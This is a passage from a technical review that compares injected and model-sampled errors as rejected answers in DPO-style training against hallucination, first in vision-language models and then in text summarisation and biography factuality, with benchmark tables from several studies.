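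A weaker judge made the results worse. When the 7B model judged its own samples on POVID's prompts, it scored 2.72 on MMHal-Bench, compared with 2.94 when the 34B model was the judge. The untrained model scored 2.75. On held-out pairs, the 7B judge was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the 34B judge on POVID and about 12 points less accurate on the other two datasets. Changing the judge therefore changed the MMHal-Bench score by 0.22, more than injection's 0.13 lead over sampling. Amirloo and colleagues mention claim-by-claim checking as a promising alternative but did not try it.

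They also trained the model on its own answers with reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted to VLFeedback. With the PPO algorithm and POVID's prompts, the model scored 3.09 on MMHal-Bench, about the same as with injected pairs. Its coverage was 67.19%, so it did not gain the fuller descriptions. With a second algorithm, RLOO, it scored only 2.72 on MMHal-Bench, so these results weakly support sampling.

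### Changing only the rejected answer

A more precise experiment in the same paper kept the questions and chosen answers fixed. Amirloo and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from VLFeedback, where GPT-4V had ranked the answers of twelve models. They trained LLaVA-1.6 once on the original pairs and once on pairs with new rejected answers, which GPT-4 made by rewriting the chosen answers with realistic errors.

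Injected errors gave better results on MMHal-Bench (3.33 against 3.00) and LLaVA-Bench (86.65 against 83.10). They gave slightly worse results on POPE (85.59 against 86.31) and much worse ones on MM-Vet (37.98 against 43.21). Coverage was almost the same.

The rejected answers in the original pairs did not come from LLaVA-1.6, so this experiment compares two kinds of answer from outside the model. The lower-ranked answer in an original pair may contain no error. If one model writes "a grey cat on a table beside a bowl" and another writes "a cat on a table", GPT-4V will probably rank the first higher, but the pair does not train the model to avoid a hallucination. The answers may also differ in style, which is why Amirloo and colleagues replaced them. Injection puts an intended error in every pair and keeps most of the wording the same.

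GPT-4 wrote these errors without seeing the photograph, because its prompt contained only the question and the answer. It could add a spoon beside the bowl without knowing whether one was there. The pairs still worked about as well overall as the ranked ones, or better if avoiding hallucination matters more than the knowledge that MM-Vet tests.

In their main results, Amirloo and colleagues use a different version of the injected VLFeedback pairs. The model trained on it scored 87.52 on POPE and 88.64 on LLaVA-Bench. That version also changes the questions and the chosen answers, so the model's lead over the one trained on ranked pairs does not measure the effect of injection alone.

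Further tests compared injected errors with rejected answers that the model wrote with most of the image masked (the BDHS method). All the runs in the table used 5,000 examples.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench | Coverage (%) | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | Injected by GPT-4V | 88.18 | 2.93 | 71.80 | 81.89 |
| POVID | Masked view, written before training | 88.75 | 2.71 | 75.58 | 86.33 |
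| POVID | Masked view, written during training | 88.83 | 2.99 | 74.09 | 85.03 |
| VLFeedback, LLaVA-1.5 only | Injected by GPT-4 | 87.52 | 3.01 | 70.13 | 88.64 |
| VLFeedback, LLaVA-1.5 only | Masked view, written before training | 88.10 | 2.87 | 72.43 | 86.68 |

These results do not clearly favour either source of errors. The model's own guesses gave higher coverage with both sets of chosen answers. Injected errors did better on MMHal-Bench unless the model kept writing new guesses as it trained. Which source did better on LLaVA-Bench depended on the chosen answers. If the model's own errors were much more useful than injected ones, we would expect a wider gap. But guesses made with about 1% of the image tokens may be no closer to the model's ordinary mistakes than GPT-4V's edits are.

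Injected errors seem to work better when they are realistic. Amirloo and colleagues tried using a less capable language model as the editor, and also adding obvious giveaways, such as a sentence stating that the response is factually incorrect. Performance dropped in both cases, though they don't give the scores. They suspect that the model being trained can learn to avoid the giveaway instead of the false claim.

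### A shortcut in injected pairs

Reward models trained on the same datasets suggest that even POVID's more careful edits leave something a model can exploit. Amirloo and colleagues trained these models to tell chosen from rejected answers, then tested them on held-out pairs from each dataset, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model built on | Trained on | POVID (%) | RLHF-V (%) | VLFeedback (%) |
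|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | POVID | 99 | 24 | 56 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | RLHF-V | 12 | 86 | 52 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | POVID | 99 | 34 | 59 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | POVID and RLHF-V | 97 | 68 | 63 |

Reward models trained on only POVID or only RLHF-V did far worse than chance on the other dataset. A model that had learned to check answers against the image should do well on both. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned to recognise the unedited answer. That answer is chosen in POVID but rejected in RLHF-V, so a preference based on it that was learned from one dataset would give the wrong label on the other.

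DPO could learn the same shortcut, since it fits an implicit reward to the same pairs, but the benchmark gains after DPO on POVID show that the model also learns something else. When Amirloo and colleagues used the POVID reward model for reinforcement learning, however, the trained model's responses collapsed. They did not test whether the reward models could pick the unedited answer without the image, which would show how much of the signal is in the text alone.

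### Changing only the chosen answer

Yu, Xu and colleagues varied the chosen answer and kept the rejected one the same. They first trained LLaVA-1.5 with the dataset's answers as the chosen ones, then compared two versions of a second round. In one version, both answers in each pair were the model's own, selected by their classifier. The other version used the same rejected answers but took the chosen ones from the dataset. Both versions used ordinary DPO and apparently started from the first-round model.

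| Training | Object HalBench, response level (%) | Object HalBench, object level (%) | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round only | 48.67 | 14.55 | 2.53 | 50 |
| Second round, dataset's answers chosen | 24.33 | 7.20 | 2.40 | 48 |
| Second round, own answers chosen | 13.67 | 3.45 | 2.86 | 34 |

When the chosen answers came from the model itself, 41 of the 300 Object HalBench descriptions contained a false object, compared with 73 when the chosen answers came from the dataset. The difference is too large to attribute to chance. Longer replies don't seem to explain it either, because the share of mentioned objects that were false was also roughly twice as high with the dataset's answers.

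For describing photographs, training on the dataset's answers still halved the response-level rate from the first round, about 70% of the improvement from training on the model's own answers. On MMHal-Bench, the dataset's answers brought almost no improvement, and the average score fell slightly.

Part of the gap may come from repetition, since a second round on dataset answers gave the model less new material than the sampled answers did. The classifier's training labels follow MMHal-Bench's scale, which may also give the sampled answers an advantage on that benchmark. Yu, Xu and colleagues present one example in which continued training on dataset answers made the 13B model repeat itself.

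This experiment is often relevant to injection because POVID also takes its chosen answers from a dataset. It suggests that some of the weakness of injected pairs could come from their chosen answers rather than from the errors an outside model writes. But it can't show whether those errors are worse than the errors of the model being trained, since that model wrote the rejected answers in both versions.

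Amirloo and colleagues also varied the chosen answers, this time pairing them with rejected answers that contained injected errors. The chosen answers came from either GPT-4V or LLaVA-1.5 7B, which is weaker than the model they were training. Those from LLaVA-1.5 led to slightly better scores on POPE (87.52 against 86.78), LLaVA-Bench (88.64 against 86.77) and MM-Vet (42.16 against 40.14), and about equal scores on MMHal-Bench.

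One explanation is that LLaVA-1.6 assigns higher probability to LLaVA-1.5's answers than to GPT-4V's, which would fit the argument for on-policy chosen answers. Amirloo and colleagues didn't measure those probabilities. The two sets also cover different questions, because each contains only the examples where that model's answer ranked best. LLaVA-1.5 probably ranked best on easier questions, and its answers there may have been more reliable than usual.

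### Making the same answers more likely

Yang and colleagues kept the pairs the same and changed the model that DPO starts from. They compared DPO from the original LLaVA-1.5 with OPA-DPO, which first fine-tunes the model on the chosen answers. They argue from the KL-divergence that DPO should work much better once the chosen answers are likely under the starting model.

Fine-tuning before DPO roughly halved the 7B model's Hal score on AMBER, from 22.6% with DPO alone to 11.6%. Coverage was almost unchanged (47.9% against 48.0%), so the improvement did not come from mentioning less. With half the examples, the two steps together scored 15.1%, still better than DPO alone on the full set.

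But fine-tuning also reduces hallucination to 23.2% by itself. If fine-tuning made DPO more effective, the two steps together should reduce hallucination more than we would expect from their separate effects. Suppose each step removed a fixed share of the hallucinated descriptions, whether or not the other step took place. On AMBER, DPO alone leaves 65% of them and fine-tuning alone leaves 67%, so both together would leave about 44%, or a rate of 15.1%. The table shows the same calculation for both model sizes and both benchmarks, with all figures given as percentages of descriptions with a hallucinated object.

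| Model and benchmark | Untrained | DPO only | Fine-tuning only | Both, expected | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AMBER | 34.7 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 11.6 |
| 7B, Object HalBench | 55.67 | 23.00 | 28.00 | 11.6 | 13.00 |
| 13B, AMBER | 31.8 | 27.5 | 21.4 | 18.5 | 12.8 |
| 13B, Object HalBench | 51.00 | 32.67 | 31.33 | 20.1 | 16.33 |

In three of the four cases, the combination did better than expected, which gives some support to Yang and colleagues' account. But the extra benefit is a few percentage points, and two useful steps working independently would have produced most of the improvement. The combined method also trains for two more epochs than DPO alone.

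The 13B results support their case a little more. On AMBER, doubling the data from 2,400 to 4,800 examples did not help DPO alone, and the rate rose from 25.6% to 27.5%. When fine-tuning came before DPO, the rate fell from 15.7% to 12.8%. On Object HalBench, however, more data helped both versions.

None of this compares injected with sampled errors. Yang and colleagues criticise injection, but their experiments include POVID and HALVA only as finished models, which other groups trained on different data and in different ways.

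In Nam and Jeong's experiment, a visual cue made LLaVA-1.5's samples less typical of what it writes from the photograph alone, yet training on them worked better than training on samples made without the cue. This suggests that an answer's likelihood under the model isn't all that matters. A chosen answer that correctly mentions an object, such as a bowl, may be worth more than a likelier one that leaves it out, provided the model can still learn it.

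### Why the results seem to conflict

Injection does well in Amirloo and colleagues' experiments and poorly in most published comparisons since then. Part of the conflict disappears when we consider the chosen and rejected answers separately. LLaVA-1.6 had already trained on the answers that POVID uses as its chosen ones, so they were probably quite likely under the reference model. Yu, Xu and colleagues took their dataset answers from RLHF-V and VLFeedback, where people had edited the answers or other models had written them. A dataset answer may therefore make a good chosen answer when it is already likely under the reference model and a poor one otherwise. This fits both results, although neither group measured how likely the answers were.

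The sampled pairs also differ greatly in quality. Amirloo and colleagues used a single judgment to compare two whole answers and, as far as they describe the procedure, kept pairs even when the better answer contained errors. Yu, Xu and colleagues discarded any prompt without a clean answer. Sampling with a weak judge and sampling with a strict filter are almost different methods, and these experiments compare injection only with the first.

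The base models and the measures differ too. LLaVA-1.6 is stronger than LLaVA-1.5, so fewer of its samples should contain a useful mistake, while GPT-4V can write an error into any answer. Most of the later evidence for sampling is lower rates of false objects in descriptions, which Amirloo and colleagues don't report. Their largest difference was in coverage, which many of the later methods reduce. Injected pairs may encourage fuller descriptions and sampled pairs more cautious ones, in which case each would look better on the benchmarks used to test it.

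Yu, Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that the model's own errors may not always work better as rejected answers. In their tests, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 48.67% after their first round, which used the model's own errors, and 36.67% for POVID, which used GPT-4V's errors. On MMHal-Bench, the first round did better, with a hallucination rate of 50% compared with POVID's 56%. The comparison was not controlled, since the first round lasted only one epoch with a high $\beta$ of 0.5, which holds the model close to the reference model, and POVID used different questions and added a stage with noisy images.

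A direct test would vary only whether the model was likely to make the error. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 describes the photograph as "a grey dog on a table beside a bowl", and an editor changes "dog" to "cat" to make the chosen answer. One copy of the model trains with its original sentence as the rejected answer, and another trains with "a grey rabbit on a table beside a bowl", where an outside model chose the animal. Both pairs would have the same chosen answer, and their rejected answers would match in length and in the position of the error.

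In APASI, Lu and colleagues came fairly close to changing only how the pairs were made. They held the chosen answers fixed and found that false objects the model associates with the scene worked better than random ones. But the model itself wrote the sentence around the object in both versions, so the experiment does not show how well GPT-4V's errors would have worked instead.

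## What carries over to factuality training without images

Language models also make false statements when there is no image. A model may summarize an article and add a detail that isn't in it, or get someone's birthplace wrong in a biography it writes from memory. Developers also use DPO to reduce these errors, and they build the preference pairs in much the same ways. How far the findings from photographs apply depends mainly on where the model gets its facts.

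| | Photograph | Document | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Image and question | Document and a request to summarise it | Question only |
| What a judge checks against | The image | The document | Wikipedia or a web search |
| Why a statement is wrong | The model overlooked or misread the image | The model overlooked or misread the document | The model recalled a fact wrongly or never learned it |
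| How to hide the evidence | Noise or a mask | Leave the document out | No equivalent |

Summarising a document is the closer parallel to describing a photograph, because in both tasks the input contains the right answer. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) uses the example of a news story about an emaciated owl from Flintshire. A summary that says the owl was from Nottinghamshire is like a caption that puts the cat under the table.

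Answering from memory is different because the model may never have learned the fact. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a biography that calls the cellist Yo-Yo Ma a flautist. If the model learned that he plays the cello but failed to recall it, preference training could help. If it never learned this, pairs about other musicians cannot supply the fact and can at best teach the model to leave the instrument out.

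### What should transfer in principle

The DPO loss has the same form when $m$ is a document, or when there is no $m$. The argument about matching the model's own errors should therefore hold in all three settings. If a summariser would wrongly write "Nottinghamshire", a pair that rejects "Bettisfield" corrects that error more slowly than a pair that rejects "Nottinghamshire". This follows from the gradient of a single update, and only experiments can show how much it matters over a whole training run.

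The likelihood of the chosen answer should matter too, and probably more for answers from memory. The model can learn to connect a bowl mentioned in a chosen caption with the bowl in the photograph, but nothing in the question points to an obscure birthplace given in a chosen biography. The model may simply learn to state birthplaces, whether or not it knows them.

Hiding the evidence has a direct counterpart in summarisation. *SCOPE* (2025) creates unfaithful text by mixing in output from a language model that does not see the document. On summaries of messenger conversations, training went through three regimes as the share of that output increased, so the amount matters here as it does with noise on images. But a biography question contains no evidence to hide, and removing the person's name would only produce a biography of somebody else.

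### Written errors and real ones in summaries

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compared the errors that summarisation models make with those in synthetic datasets and found that they differed significantly. Error detectors trained on the synthetic data did poorly on the models' real errors. The real errors also differed between two collections of news articles, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, so synthetic errors modelled on one would probably not suit the other.

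*Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) reports more encouraging results. Its detectors, also trained on synthetic errors, generalised to other generators, error patterns and tasks. Generalising in these ways may still be easier than recognising the errors a summariser makes unprompted. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) gives a practical reason for using synthetic errors, which is that developers rarely have enough real ones to begin with.

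All of this concerns detectors, which have to recognise errors, whereas DPO has to stop a model making them. Cao and Wang tested the training itself. They first annotated 600 summaries by two models, BART and PEGASUS. On XSum, 58.7% of BART's summaries contained something that the article did not support and Wikipedia did not confirm. They then produced wrong summaries in four main ways, here applied to the owl:

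- They swapped a name for another of the same type from the article, which turned Flintshire into Bettisfield.
- They deleted the name and had BART fill the gap without seeing the article, which gave "a field in South Yorkshire".
- They had a summariser read the article and continue the correct summary from just before the name, which gave Nottinghamshire.
- They took the model's own summaries and kept those in which the first token of a name or number had a low probability. One described an injured golden owl in Lancashire.

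Their training uses a contrastive loss instead of DPO. Each article comes with correct summaries, usually the reference and a version translated into German and back, and with wrong ones. For two correct summaries $a$ and $b$, the loss is

$$\ell_{ab}=-\log\frac{e^{s(a,b)}}{\sum_{c\neq a}e^{s(a,c)}}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of two summaries, and $c$ runs over all the article's summaries, correct and wrong, except $a$. The loss falls as the correct summaries become more similar to each other than to the wrong ones. Cao and Wang combine these terms for every pair of correct summaries and add the result to the ordinary supervised loss.

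The table gives QuestEval scores, where higher is better. QuestEval generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether each text answers the questions generated from the other.

| Wrong summaries used | BART, XSum | BART, CNN/DailyMail | PEGASUS, XSum | PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.09 | 50.94 | 32.50 | 50.21 |
| Names swapped | 33.30 | 51.05 | 33.09 | 51.16 |
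| Names filled in without the article | 33.32 | 50.98 | 33.09 | 51.13 |
| Text regenerated with the article | 33.15 | 51.04 | 33.09 | 50.99 |
| Model's own low-confidence summaries | 33.35 | 51.05 | 33.21 | 50.85 |

Training on the model's own errors scored highest or tied for highest in three columns and lowest of the four methods in the fourth. But the methods never differed by more than about 0.3 points, so the source of the errors made little difference. Hiding the article from BART while it filled in the names didn't visibly lower scores either. For BART on CNN/DailyMail, adding any one kind of edited summary to the model's own raised the score from 51.05 to between 51.13 and 51.32, but it also gave the model more wrong summaries to learn from.

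The choice of loss made a larger difference. Cao and Wang also tried unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of every token in a wrong summary. With the models' own low-confidence summaries, it reduced the XSum score to 32.01 for BART and 31.66 for PEGASUS, below the scores from training without wrong summaries. This was probably because most words in such a summary are correct, and the loss penalises them all. DPO also lowers the probability of correct words in a rejected answer, although the chosen answer raises it again for some of them. The near tie under the contrastive loss might therefore not hold under DPO.

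### Injected and corrected pairs in clinical notes

In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models to write discharge instructions from hospital notes. They compared injected pairs, for which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 worsened the reference summary, with corrected pairs, for which the same models improved a summary written by a smaller language model.

The table shows F1 scores for how well the medical terms in each summary matched those in the reference, with GPT-4 as the editor.

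| Training | Llama-2 7B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 35.47 | 31.83 |
| DPO, injected pairs | 36.82 | 34.76 |
| DPO, corrected pairs | 32.95 | 33.64 |

Injection won for both models, but the comparison favours it in several ways. The chosen answer in an injected pair is a reference summary, so a score based on references favours models trained on those pairs. The rejected answers in Llama-2's corrected pairs came from the smaller model, so they were not Llama-2's own errors. Many of the corrections also seem to have been poor. One doctor and two medical students reviewed ten examples, and on average preferred GPT-4's "improved" summary to the original only 27% of the time. If that small sample is representative, most of the corrected pairs had the wrong label.

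For GPT-2, where the corrected pairs did help, the two methods were close on the other measures. GPT-4 rated factual consistency at 4.42 out of 10 after training on injected pairs and 4.34 after training on corrected pairs. Human reviewers preferred the model trained on injected pairs to the supervised model in 78% of comparisons, and preferred the model trained on corrected pairs in 72%.

The injected errors were unusual because GPT-4 was prompted to add details from the note that were not needed for treatment and to omit details that were. In one example, it dropped "shortness of breath" and "palpitations" from the symptoms for which a patient should see a doctor. The doctor who checked this summary counted both omissions, but none of the additions, as errors. These pairs therefore train the model to keep important details, while many visual methods make models mention less.

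GPT-4 also made lighter edits than GPT-3.5, and its pairs worked better. This fits the case for closely matched answers, but GPT-4 was also better at making edits that the reviewers counted as errors. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) used GPT-4o on a much larger scale to write "marginally wrong" answers for about 131,000 pairs. Factual inaccuracy was only one of its twelve error types, which also included spelling mistakes and excessive length, so training on its pairs targets much more than factuality.

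### Sampled pairs with similar wording

Sampling can also produce closely matched summaries. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi et al., 2024) takes the chosen summary from beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall, and the rejected one from random sampling. The method needs no judge because beam search is more faithful on average. However, individual labels can be wrong, and the two summaries may differ in many ways besides their facts.

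Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, instead compare summaries with similar wording, such as the first and second candidates from beam search. They keep a pair only if two automatic measures of factuality agree on which summary is better. On XSum, they scored summaries from a version of Llama-3.2 with AlignScore, another factuality measure. The first candidate scored 86.1, the second 85.3, and a random sample 67.3. The similar pairs were therefore much closer in average quality than Choi and colleagues' pairs. Ye and colleagues still conclude that similar pairs improve factuality more, provided the labels are accurate enough.

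This weakens one argument for injection, since there are ways to get matched wording without an outside editor. But as with images, better models make fewer errors to sample. In tests for *TrueBrief* (2026), 76 of 100 summaries from a 0.5-billion-parameter model counted as hallucinated, compared with 31 of 100 from a 3-billion-parameter model. The larger models were also worse at detecting their own hallucinations, so a model that judges its own samples may judge them less accurately as it improves.

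### Biographies from memory

Tian and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to write biographies and answer medical questions. They sampled ten biographies for each of 296 people, and GPT-3.5 split these into claims. A smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia, and a biography's score was the share of its claims that passed. Any two biographies of the same person with different scores formed a pair, for up to 45 pairs per person.

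Another judge needed no reference text. It turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and sampled 20 answers from Llama-1. The size of the largest group of matching answers gave the claim's score, so the score measured the model's confidence rather than whether the claim was true. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Llama-2, on people and medical conditions outside the training set.

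| Training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, false | Medical, correct | Medical, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| DPO, judged by Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| DPO, judged by confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

Training on pairs from either judge cut the number of false claims in biographies by about 60%. The confidence judge had no access to the facts, so some of the errors must have been claims in which the model had low confidence. Training on pairs judged against Wikipedia also increased the number of correct claims. Human checkers found that the share of correct claims in Llama-1's biographies rose from 58% to 85%, so the gains were not just an artefact of the automatic scoring.

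These were not strictly sampled pairs. Tian and colleagues say that the training answers came from Llama-1, so Llama-2 may have learned from another model's errors. But each model went through supervised fine-tuning on all the answers before DPO, which should have made it likely to produce both the chosen and the rejected ones. The experiment shows that sampling and checking works for answers from memory, but it includes no injected pairs for comparison.

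### Better answers that made the model worse

The clearest text-only evidence about chosen answers comes from *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama-2 7B on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183. In one version, the model wrote both answers in each pair, and a Wikipedia-based score ranked them. In the other, the chosen answer came from the same base model given relevant documents, and the rejected answer came from the model without them. FActScore is the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies.

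| Training | Correct claims | False claims | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| None, but with documents in the prompt | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4 |
| Supervised, own answers | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| Supervised, answers written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| DPO, own answers chosen | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| DPO, answers written with documents chosen | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

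The answers written with documents were much more accurate, yet training on them made the model far less accurate. It produced about ten more claims per biography than after supervised training on the same kind of answer, but slightly fewer correct ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that these answers contain facts the model does not know, so training encourages it to write unfamiliar information. The increase in claims fits this explanation well, since the model seems to have learned to include more specific details without learning the facts themselves.

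The two versions differed in more than their chosen answers. They started from different supervised models, and only the first scored each answer before pairing it. Some of the answers written with documents were probably worse than the rejected answers they were paired with. But these mislabeled pairs seem unlikely to explain the whole 12-point drop, since the answers written with documents were much better on average.

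This result shows the sharpest difference between images and memory. With Nam and Jeong's visual cue, hallucination fell even though DPO omitted the cue. The objects it listed were still in the photograph, whereas nothing in Lin and colleagues' prompts supported the new facts once the documents were removed. Nam and Jeong also used the cue for both answers in a pair, which may have helped. In the visual experiments, dataset answers worked less well as chosen answers than LLaVA-1.5's own but still reduced hallucination, whereas here the more accurate answers increased it.

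Lin and colleagues then applied the lesson to Llama-2 70B and a wide range of instructions. For questions about facts, they replaced human-written demonstrations with the model's own answers and added DPO pairs ranked by factual accuracy. Compared with the standard procedure, this reduced false claims per biography from 35.0 to 28.5 and raised correct ones from 24.6 to 25.9, without making the model worse at following instructions. Its FActScore of 47.9% was still below the 53.1% it reached before this training with five example biographies in its prompt, although it made far fewer claims then.

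Avoiding unfamiliar facts doesn't help a developer who wants to teach them. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) first trains the model on the source text, then uses correct answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. Most of the rejected answers are also correct and differ from the chosen ones only in style. The method reverses the direction of training on those pairs and weights them so that the effects of style cancel out. A visual dataset that pairs ground-truth captions with unchecked samples could have the same problem.

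### Factuality training since 2025

More recent methods mostly keep the model's own answers and refine how they use them. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses sampled pairs in which the chosen answer also contains errors. It labels each sentence as correct or incorrect, then trains only on the correct sentences in the chosen answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer. If the chosen answer were a caption that correctly mentioned a cat in one sentence and invented a chair in another, the same idea would raise the probability of the cat sentence without also raising that of the chair sentence.

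*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) samples ten answers per question and picks the two with the largest difference in factual precision, as long as their lengths differ by no more than 10%. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, so without this limit DPO would train the model to write less. AMBER's coverage score reveals the same problem in visual models.

Other methods use reinforcement learning and generate new answers throughout training. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two of these as baselines. One rewards detail, relevance and the share of claims that retrieved evidence supports. The other gives an all-or-nothing reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ties its reward to correct facts that the base model has already expressed, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar facts do harm. All three methods train on the model's current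 answers, so their results do not show how injected errors would have performed.

### The missing comparison

No published text-only experiment appears to train the same model with DPO on injected and on sampled pairs while keeping the prompts and chosen answers fixed. CLIFF compares injected and sampled errors but uses a different loss, and SYNFAC-EDIT uses DPO but compares injecting errors with correcting them. The view that the model's own errors make better rejected answers in text is therefore based on an argument about the gradient and on analogy with images. There is stronger evidence for using chosen answers that are familiar to the model, at least for biographies.

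The closest comparison without images comes from audio. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to reason about recordings and finds synthetic wrong reasoning more effective in DPO than wrong reasoning sampled from the base model. Sampling yields a usable example only when the model writes out its reasoning and gets the answer wrong, which limits the number and variety of errors.

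Under the base model, the sampled wrong reasoning had a log-probability 1.743 nats per token higher than the synthetic wrong reasoning, so a typical token in it was nearly six times as likely. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap was 0.333 nats, a factor of 1.4. The synthetic errors were therefore not far outside what the reference model might write. But the sampled errors came from the model before fine-tuning, so they may no longer have been typical of the reference model either. Sampling them again after fine-tuning would have made the test fairer.

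There also seems to be no test of whether preference training on images makes a vision-language model more accurate about facts in text. Nam and Jeong's evaluation, for example, covers hallucination in descriptions, visual reasoning and the quality of the image encoder. A pair about the cat teaches the model to match its words to a photograph, and there is little reason to expect this to improve its knowledge of Yo-Yo Ma. The training could make the model more cautious in general, which would reduce the number of false claims in biographies and possibly the number of correct ones too. Running Tian and colleagues' biography test on LLaVA-1.5 before and after RLAIF-V or POVID training would be a simple way to find out.
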